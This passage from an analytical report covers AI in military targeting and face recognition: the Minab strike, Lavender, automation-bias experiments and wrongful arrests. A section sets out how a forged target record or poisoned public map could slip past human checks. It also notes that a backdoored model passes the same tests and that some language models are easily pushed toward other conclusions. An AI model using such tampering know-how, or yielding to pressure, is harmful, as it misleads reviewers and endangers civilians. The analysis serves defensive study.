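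Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, so it is unlikely that one person made the story up. But people inside the Pentagon could still have found it convenient to blame the software.

### The dispute over AI's part

Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

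Both accounts can be true, because staff can rely on a safeguard that the supplier never promised. After the strike, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The new tools suggest that such a check was possible before the war and that neither the company nor the military had made sure it existed, though they are not an admission of fault.

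Livingstone reports that former officials blame people rather than software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find staff for it. If he is right, the military adopted faster software while it was short of people who knew how to question the choice of a target.

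Accounts also differ on how directly AI chose the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended it. The Decoder relays a claim that Claude, the Anthropic model the Pentagon was then trying to remove, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The two accounts of Claude may differ partly in wording, since a model that identifies points of interest can shape a target list without producing it. Nobody has shown that Maven or Claude malfunctioned.

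The best evidence that such a mistake can happen without AI is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out the wrong location for it. The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to raise the alarm, but the attack went ahead. Minab also involved out-of-date records, reviews that depended on them, and a doubt that never reached the right people.

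The target in Belgrade was the only one the CIA nominated in that campaign, whereas planners in 2026 approved over 1,000 in days. If 99.9% of the entries on a list of 1,000 are right, about one building is still wrong. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and at the same error rate five or six of them would be wrong. Software that lets a small staff approve ten times as many targets leads to ten times as many mistakes unless the records improve.

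Advocates of Maven argue that it makes strikes more precise. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in civilian deaths doesn't by itself show that Maven caused the rise, because a war with more strikes on cities kills more civilians whatever software the planners use. Separating Maven's effect from the effect of more strikes would require the Pentagon to publish civilian deaths per strike for similar targets with and without Maven.

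### What the UN mission concluded

On 17 September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

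This does not mean that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, opens by stating that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", but the passages it quotes contain a narrower finding of recklessness. In the mission's view, the attackers aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* cites an early US assessment that the military did not intentionally target the school and may have hit it by mistake. In both accounts the mistake was about what the building was, but they differ on how much the people who ordered the strike should have doubted their identification of it.

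The UN mission found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg stressed the old label instead. If there was such a tip, the label would have made it more believable, because a commander is much more likely to be in a naval facility than in a primary school.

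The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious, and the State Department gave the findings no credence. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called for a war crimes investigation and said the US appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. The mission's findings are not binding, and the evidence that could best test them is in the Pentagon's unpublished report.

### A corrupted record and a working system

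On the published evidence, the data corruption at Minab was accidental. The record was correct when someone entered it but became wrong when the site changed, and nobody has suggested that anyone altered it on purpose. Maven apparently processed the record as designed, so testing Maven's accuracy before the war would not have revealed the problem.

The people choosing targets did not know about the school at Minab, but the military knew that its records went out of date. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the database in 2020. A commander who approves 1,000 entries from such a database can expect some of them to be wrong, even if he can't tell which, so an error like the one at Minab was foreseeable.

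The error was so hard to stop because the planners depended on software. They could not have prepared that many strikes in the time they had without it, and the same shortage of time left little room to question any one entry. They could have reduced the number of strikes required, since limiting the first day to 200 targets would have left five times as long for each.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system labelled people, whereas the false label at Minab was on a building. The Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it used machine learning to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The signs included changing phones often and being in a chat group with a known militant.

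At its peak the system marked some 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred labels by hand and found that about 90% were correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat a label almost as an order, without examining the reasons for it. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

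If 10% of the 37,000 people on a list were marked in error, 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. In a population of over two million, a system would make that many errors by wrongly flagging fewer than one person in 500. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The short check that a target was male was also poorly suited to catching the mistakes that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who used a phone that a militant had once owned. Most of them were presumably men, so they would pass. One source said that developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. Those labels would teach the model to mark rescue workers, and a reviewer who used the same loose definition would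 count the results as correct. The true error rate could then be well above 10%.

The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Later that month The Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk by a data science chief in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine learning tool that started from known members of a group, ranked other people by their resemblance to them, and had found more than 200 new targets during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. He too insisted that people made the decisions. His talk is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it used no AI system to identify militants, but it doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed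 the names after October 2023.

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May. At that time, Gaza's health ministry put total deaths at around 53,000. If both figures are right, roughly one in six of the dead was a fighter whom the army could name. The army disputed the figures. The figures cannot show how many people died because of a wrong label, since the death toll also includes bystanders, people killed in strikes on buildings and people whom Lavender never marked, and the count of fighters may omit those the army had not identified.

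### What a forged target record would need

There is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with a military target database, but the Minab case shows in unusual detail the checks that a forged entry would go through.

| Check | What happened at Minab | What a forged entry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | The site kept a label from its military past | An insider with permission to edit, or a false report that staff enter in good faith |
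| Other intelligence tools | The analyst's note sat in an unconnected tool | Nothing, as long as the tools stay unconnected |
| Satellite images | Staff reportedly used images seven years old | Old images, or a building whose use is not visible from above |
| Human reviews | Reviewers trusted the label | A believable site, for example one beside a real base |
| Civilian-harm team | Nobody on the team looked | Nothing, if the team is too small to look |
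| Optional vetting | Unclear whether anyone asked for it | Supporting intelligence that agrees with the label |

None of this requires an attack on an AI model. Forging a label would still be harder in one respect than the table suggests. The Minab label was old and had once been right, whereas a new entry has a recent date, an author and presumably a source that somebody could ask about. A sudden change from "school" to "military site" should attract attention. A patient insider would do better to leave an outdated label in place and keep corrections from reaching it, because a missing update looks like ordinary neglect.

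An enemy might want one of its own missile depots relabelled as a clinic. Planners would then drop the depot from the target list, and reviewers would never see it because they review only proposed targets.

Some targeting experts hope to catch such errors by automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. This would probably have flagged the school if the map showed it. But an enemy could interfere with the comparison without access to military systems, since members of the public can suggest changes to many online maps. For example, adding a false school to the map could protect a barracks until someone checked. If a real school were missing from the map, the comparison would find nothing to contradict its military label, so it would have to treat a blank map as no information rather than as confirmation.

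## Whether human review catches wrong outputs

Governments often defend AI in security work by saying that a person makes the final decision. DHS says this about face matches on the street, and Israel's army says it about targets. If they are right, the fourth premise, that officials act on outputs without an independent check, is false. But human review only helps if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs, and several experiments have measured how often people do.

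In the example of the checkpoint that screens a million travellers, the system raises about 1,098 alerts, of which 98 are correct. If officers review every alert before stopping anyone, keeping 95% of the true alerts and dismissing 90% of the false ones, they stop about 193 people, 52% of them innocent. If they dismiss only 50% of the false ones, they stop about 593 people, 84% of them innocent. Without review, they would stop all 1,098 or so, 91% of them innocent.

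When officers keep an alert, the odds that the traveller is wanted are multiplied by the share of true alerts they keep divided by the share of false alerts they keep. The careful officers keep 95% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, so the odds rise by a factor of 9.5. The others keep 95% of true alerts and 50% of false ones, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.9. If an officer approves every alert, the odds don't change.

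### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong output, a reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the system she is checking. An officer checking a warrant alert, for example, can get it by phoning the court that issued the warrant, but not by rereading the record that produced the alert. At Minab, several reviewers in turn trusted the same outdated label.

The reviewing officer also needs time to check each alert. At 18 seconds per alert, one officer could review all 1,098 in five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, enough for a phone call, the same work would take 183 hours. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot on their minds.

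A reviewer needs the skill to spot a mistake and the freedom to act on it. Suppose an officer knows that only 9% of alerts are right, but expects releasing a wanted traveller to hurt his career 20 times as much as delaying an innocent one. If delaying an innocent traveller counts as 1 unit of harm to his career, the expected harm is 1.8 units (0.09 × 20) for releasing a flagged traveller and 0.91 units for stopping one. The officer will therefore stop every flagged traveller, even though he knows most of the alerts are wrong.

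### How well people compare faces

People recognise friends so easily that they underestimate how hard it is to compare strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. The officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph showed the student at their desk. Each false photograph showed the person who looked most like the student in a group of 17 students of the same sex. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones, although the pictures were only days old and a real impostor could choose from far more than 17 faces.

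Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits. On a standard test of 40 face pairs, the officers scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. But some people made no mistakes, so an agency could improve its checks by testing candidates before giving them the job.

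Face recognition software makes it harder for people to compare faces, because it searches for lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues had software search a database of more than a million photographs for the eight most similar to each passport applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar of the eight with an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that none of the photographs matched.

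Passport officers who reviewed such lists at work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They chose the wrong person less often than the other two groups but missed the right one just as often.

The adults' photographs were nearly ten years apart on average, so a border officer with a recent picture should do better. An agency still can't assume that officers who reject 90% of random strangers will also dismiss 90% of false alerts, because the software flags people whose faces resemble someone on the watchlist.

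### How a displayed verdict changes the comparison

A reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before giving her own. To measure the effect of this, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw only the faces. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

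Volunteers mistook two strangers for the same person 19% of the time when they saw no label. The rate was 25% when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people". Labels attributed to a person had almost the same effect as those attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement.

One explanation would be that the label distracted people from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence she demands before saying "same" (the criterion):

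sensitivity = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *h* is the share of pairs showing the same person that a reviewer calls the same, *f* is the share of pairs showing different people that she calls the same, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a gap within the margin of error. The criterion fell from 0.27 with the "different" label to 0.05 with the "same" label. The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones about equally well with either label, but the "same" label lowered their threshold for declaring a match.

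The table applies the volunteers' rates to the checkpoint only as an illustration, because the volunteers were untrained and the pairs were unusually hard.

| Review of the 1,098 alerts | Wanted people stopped | Innocent people stopped | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 98 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Volunteers who see "same person" | 71 | 250 | 78% |
| Volunteers who see no label | 69 | 190 | 73% |
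| The careful officers imagined above | 93 | 100 | 52% |

Hiding the verdict would spare 60 innocent people. Replacing the volunteers with the careful officers would spare another 90 and catch 24 more wanted people, so in this example the reviewers' skill matters more than whether they see the verdict.

Telling reviewers to be careful may not help much. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that labels swayed people who had been told to ignore them. The machine's influence also grows when the face is harder to see, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found with masks in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that it grows when people are in a hurry, too. People also get worse at comparing faces over a long session, and *Face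 matching in a long task* reports that compulsory rests and changes of desk did not prevent this.

Good advice from software improves people's decisions. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that it helps them notice impostors, who are easy to overlook because they are rare. Combining separate judgements can work even better. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, combining one forensic examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements or using the algorithm alone. Unlike an officer at a gate, those examiners had months to work and did not see the algorithm's answer.

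### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Rejecting a correct AI output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

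People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers for every five planes in practice rounds, little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system.

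In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good switches from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the picture showed enough to identify the plane, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including ones where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

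The cadets were better than the civilians at resisting wrong advice, but the two groups rejected right advice at about the same rate, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI probably explain the cadets' advantage, but they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at identifying planes, although the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this. They also took the survey three years after the civilians. The experiment didn't test officers who had already reviewed dozens of targets and were still working late at night. It measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and not errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine gave no alert.

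### Reviewing what a language model writes

It is harder to tell whether human review worked on a page of text than on a face match, because an officer either accepts or rejects a match, while an analyst may correct one sentence and overlook another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that the length, conversational style and variety of language models' answers make excessive trust harder to measure by the usual methods.

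Wrong outputs get through human review partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. An analyst who has to reopen forty documents to fix a summary is much more tempted to leave it alone.

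Explaining an AI's output doesn't reliably help people judge it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model's predictions to judge someone's income or likelihood of reoffending. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the predictions. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase excessive trust, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. By that standard, references to the source documents help reviewers catch invented claims but not omissions.

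These experiments did not test intelligence analysts working on classified files. An analyst who knows a region well may notice errors that a volunteer would miss, but she may also be working to a deadline.

### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence shows how an organisation's training and written rules affect its trust in a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army uses Patriot and the US Navy uses Aegis. Both systems find aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down.

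The systems offer similar modes. In manual mode, a person labels each radar contact as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed and electronic signals. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks the threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the crews' training consisted of rote drills and did too little to develop judgement. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact, and its training manual warned that equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might fail.

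During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that war's Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had already introduced measures to put people firmly in control when the F-18 was shot down. It quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, who wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

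The crews also faced a very low base rate of missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days saw nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 flights by aircraft. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones.

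Human review can introduce an error when a system's output is correct. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) blames such accidents more on how the military buys software. He describes an earlier failure, when a Patriot computer lost precision because it had run too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running that long. The two explanations are compatible, since crews can trust a system too much while its designers misunderstand how they use it. There have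 been too few accidents to tell how much the Army's doctrine contributed, but the Vincennes case is good evidence that teaching people to distrust a machine is not enough to prevent automation bias.

### Why reviewers may miss tampering

Reviewers learn from the mistakes they see. An officer who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts knows to look for blurred photographs, namesakes with different birth dates and matches between a young man and an old one. An attacker can learn the same signs and avoid them. Modern passports are hard to alter, for example, so some impostors carry the genuine passport of someone who looks like them, as *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* describes.

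Human review would catch crude tampering. Any officer would notice if someone had altered a face recognition system to treat Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person. It would be harder to notice that an attacker had linked an innocent man to a fugitive who looked like him, because the officer would have to compare two similar faces while looking at a screen that showed them as a match. Even a perfect comparison of faces would not reveal a forged record.

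The office's statistics would hardly change if it missed most forged alerts. Suppose it handles 1,000 ordinary false alerts and five forged ones, and dismisses 90% of the ordinary ones but only 10% of the forged ones. Its overall dismissal rate would fall from 90% to 89.6%, so the office would seem to a supervisor to be working normally.

People's trust in a good system also helps well-made tampering go unnoticed. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, cited in the cadet study, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The cadets sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). People would trust a model with a backdoor just as much, because it can pass the same tests.

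If the tampering hides a person instead of accusing one, there may be no alert to review. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, calls vulnerability to adversaries a design problem rather than an operator problem. That is mostly right about hidden triggers, which no officer can see, but less true of false accusations, because a fingerprint check or a call to the issuing court can expose even a convincing one.

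### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An agency can ask the reviewer to record her own answer before it shows her the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced excessive trust in the machine. The agency also gets two separate judgements to compare.

People who answer before seeing the software's advice may cling to their first answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments worked in this order and rejected a great deal of good advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so nobody can tell how much the order contributed. Sending every disagreement to a third person would help, but it could be expensive. At the checkpoint, the careful officers would disagree with the software about 905 alerts, of which only five would be for people who really were wanted.

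An analyst who decides before seeing the AI's summary has to read the file herself, so she loses the time the summary was supposed to save. Her office could still have analysts decide first on one file in twenty and use the results to estimate how often the summaries mislead. When a second person checks the first, as EU law requires for some biometric identifications, she should also decide before seeing the first person's verdict, because in the Maryland experiment a colleague's verdict swayed people as much as a computer's.

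### Planting test cases

An office can't tell how good its reviewers are unless it already knows the right answers to some of the cases they review. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to the lists that passport officers review. One estimate they cite puts fraud at one application in 400. An office that handles 4,000 applications a month would then see about ten frauds, and it would not learn of those it missed. If it added 100 planted cases, about one application in 37 would be false, and the office would know the right answer to all 100. If its reviewers caught 80 of them, it could estimate their true detection rate at roughly 72% to 88%.

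Telling reviewers the results would also give them the feedback that passport officers usually lack. But planted cases prepare reviewers only for the kinds of deception included in those cases. An office worried about tampering should plant lookalikes and plausible forged records, designed by people who know what its reviewers normally check. In targeting, the office would also need a reliable way to remove a planted target before anyone could attack it.

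### Adding a second system

A second AI system can help if it makes different mistakes. If another recogniser also wrongly flags 0.1% of people who are not wanted, but its errors are independent of the first system's, it would repeat about one of the 1,000 false alerts. If both systems learned from similar photographs and the second repeated 30% of the first one's false alerts, 300 would remain. Requiring both systems to agree would also increase the number of wanted people missed, from two to about four if each system independently detects 98% of them.

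The two systems need different records as well as different training data. Two models that read the same outdated target database will pick the same wrong building. People are also not a fully independent check on face recognition. Howard and colleagues point out that humans and algorithms may rely on similar facial features, which would make some of the software's errors hard for people to see.

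An agency that uses a language model as a second check should not show it the first system's conclusion. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often among the easiest to push towards a different conclusion. An agency that chooses a checker by its accuracy score could therefore pick one that agrees too readily. It would do better to give the model the original evidence and a neutral question, such as "What is this building used for?", and have a person investigate if its answer differs from the first system's.

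## Wrongful accusation and redress

When reviewers miss a wrong output, often only the person it describes can still catch it. The fifth premise is that this person cannot get the mistake corrected in time.

A wrongful accusation is a state's false judgement that a particular person has broken a rule or poses a threat, for example by overstaying a visa, cashing a forged cheque or belonging to al-Qaeda. It differs from a wrong stop, which delays someone but may involve no claim about them, and from a wrong refusal, where someone is denied a flight or a visa and may never be told why. People killed in a wrong attack, such as the one at Minab, cannot ask for a correction. An accusation stays on file, where other officials will read it. To have it removed, the accused has to learn what it is, see the evidence and find somebody with the power to change the record.

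The best-documented examples come from American police forces rather than security agencies, because a criminal charge produces court papers.

### From a blurred photograph to a warrant

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon over the incident. Dillon fished for crabs in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never visited Jacksonville Beach, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against the police. The complaint gives one side's account, but in unusual detail.

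Police apparently used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through face recognition and, according to the investigating officer's notes, reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) identifies the software as FACES, which another Florida sheriff's office runs. FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so even a good search would probably have found a lookalike. The 93% was a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man in the footage. His lawyers allege that the sergeant didn't explain this and didn't pass on the other candidates or their scores.

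The investigating officer phoned Dillon that afternoon and said he was convinced Dillon was the culprit. Dillon denied it and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police to find out more, and staff at both told him the officer's call sounded like a hoax. He heard nothing further until the deputy arrived eight months later.

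In January 2024 police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but had not heard what the man said to the girl. The manager was "100%" sure the man was Dillon. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. A search of licence-plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This alone was weak evidence of innocence, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. But the manager had also called the suspect a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lives five hours away.

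According to the ACLU, the officer cited the 93% match and the manager's choice in his warrant application but left out the plate search, the regular customer and Dillon's denial. A judge signed the warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges and the state wiped his record, but his lawyers say his mugshot stayed online long afterwards.

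### Why the witness agreed with the software

The manager's choice may have added almost nothing, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. Police build a photo line-up by surrounding the suspect with people who look like him. When software has picked an innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, he will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

Suppose, using made-up rates, that a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is in the lineup. If police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his appearance, she might pick him 10% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If face recognition software found him by searching millions of faces for a lookalike, she might pick him 50% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2. An officer who started with a 20% chance that the suspect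 was guilty should raise it to 60% in the first case and 23% in the second. The witness would look equally confident to the officer in both cases.

The ACLU knows of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false facial recognition matches. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes setting aside the algorithm's suggestion and asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence. On his lawyers' account, no such evidence would have remained in Dillon's case. Better evidence may have been available. The man seems to have ordered his food through an app, which would have tied the order to a phone number, email address or bank card, but the lawyers believe police never asked for those records.

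### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car that turned out to be stolen. Software reportedly gave an 85% match between the seller and Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, time cards proved that Richardson was at work nearly 400 miles away during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. His lawyer showed police the time sheets, but prosecutors did not drop the charges until May 2026, after he had lost his job and his home.

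Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran both searches, said in 2025 that he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause, the standard American police must meet to arrest someone. His office maintains that it followed this principle with Richardson, pointing out in a statement quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) that the buyer and the buyer's brother had each picked him from a line-up. Both had met the seller in person, so they were better witnesses than the restaurant manager. But their line-ups were built around a face the software had found, so they could easily make the same mistake.

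In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames officers who treat a list of candidates as grounds for arrest. The Richardson case suggests that requiring officers to find further evidence isn't enough, because they can meet the requirement with evidence that depends on the match.

In a third case, the software may have matched the face correctly. A Jacksonville deputy investigating the online solicitation of a child used face recognition on photographs that the offender had sent, and arrested a 38-year-old father known publicly as Nick. According to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), the photographs were of Nick, but an impersonator had sent them. Face recognition can show whose face is in a picture but not who sent it, so a more accurate algorithm would only have matched him with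 more confidence.

A court separated Nick from his daughter, and the case cost him $45,000. A judge ordered the authorities to erase the record, but they did so more than a year late. Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* that prosecutors did not add the deputy to their list of officers with doubtful credibility as witnesses, because they generally keep it for dishonesty rather than mistakes. That is fair to an officer who did not lie, but it also means the list won't alert a defence lawyer in the deputy's next face recognition case to what happened in this one.

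### How warnings get lost between agencies

Whenever one agency passes a match to another, someone can leave out a warning about it. In 2025, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, passed a face match to a detective in neighbouring Fargo, who sought a nationwide warrant for Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. She spent six months in jail before the case against her collapsed. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo's police had no face recognition software of their own, no written policy on it and no training in it.

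Lipps is suing for $10 million. The city and the detective concede that the arrest may have been wrong but deny breaking the law. They say that other agencies ran the searches and that investigators also used other methods. If the court accepts this defence, the agency that makes an arrest can blame the agency that ran the software, which can reply that it only supplied a lead.

The judge who approves a warrant may not learn that software was involved. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to match bank footage of a man with a forged cheque to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In his sworn complaint, the detective wrote only that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for 15 days. Prosecutors dropped the case in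 May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed and refused, for now, to grant the detective immunity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling is not a final judgment, and the court has to take Osorio's allegations as true at this stage. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. A police force could argue that a line-up is enough, in which case the ruling would not have helped Richardson.

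Defendants who don't know that software identified them can't ask who else it listed as a possible match. Willie Allen Lynch knew about the software but still couldn't find out who else was on the list. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives used the facial recognition system FACES to identify him as the seller of fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine, although the algorithm had given the match a low confidence rating. Lynch insisted that the match was false, but he did not get the material he needed to challenge it. Details about the other candidates might have mattered to a jury, for example if the second candidate had lived on the street where the sale took place.

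Sometimes there is nothing to disclose because nobody kept a record. According to Big Brother Watch, Britain's policing inspectorate found in November 2026 that forces were not recording how they used face recognition on stored images, and that some officers treated its scores as entirely accurate. A person could become a suspect with no document explaining why.

### What Detroit agreed to change

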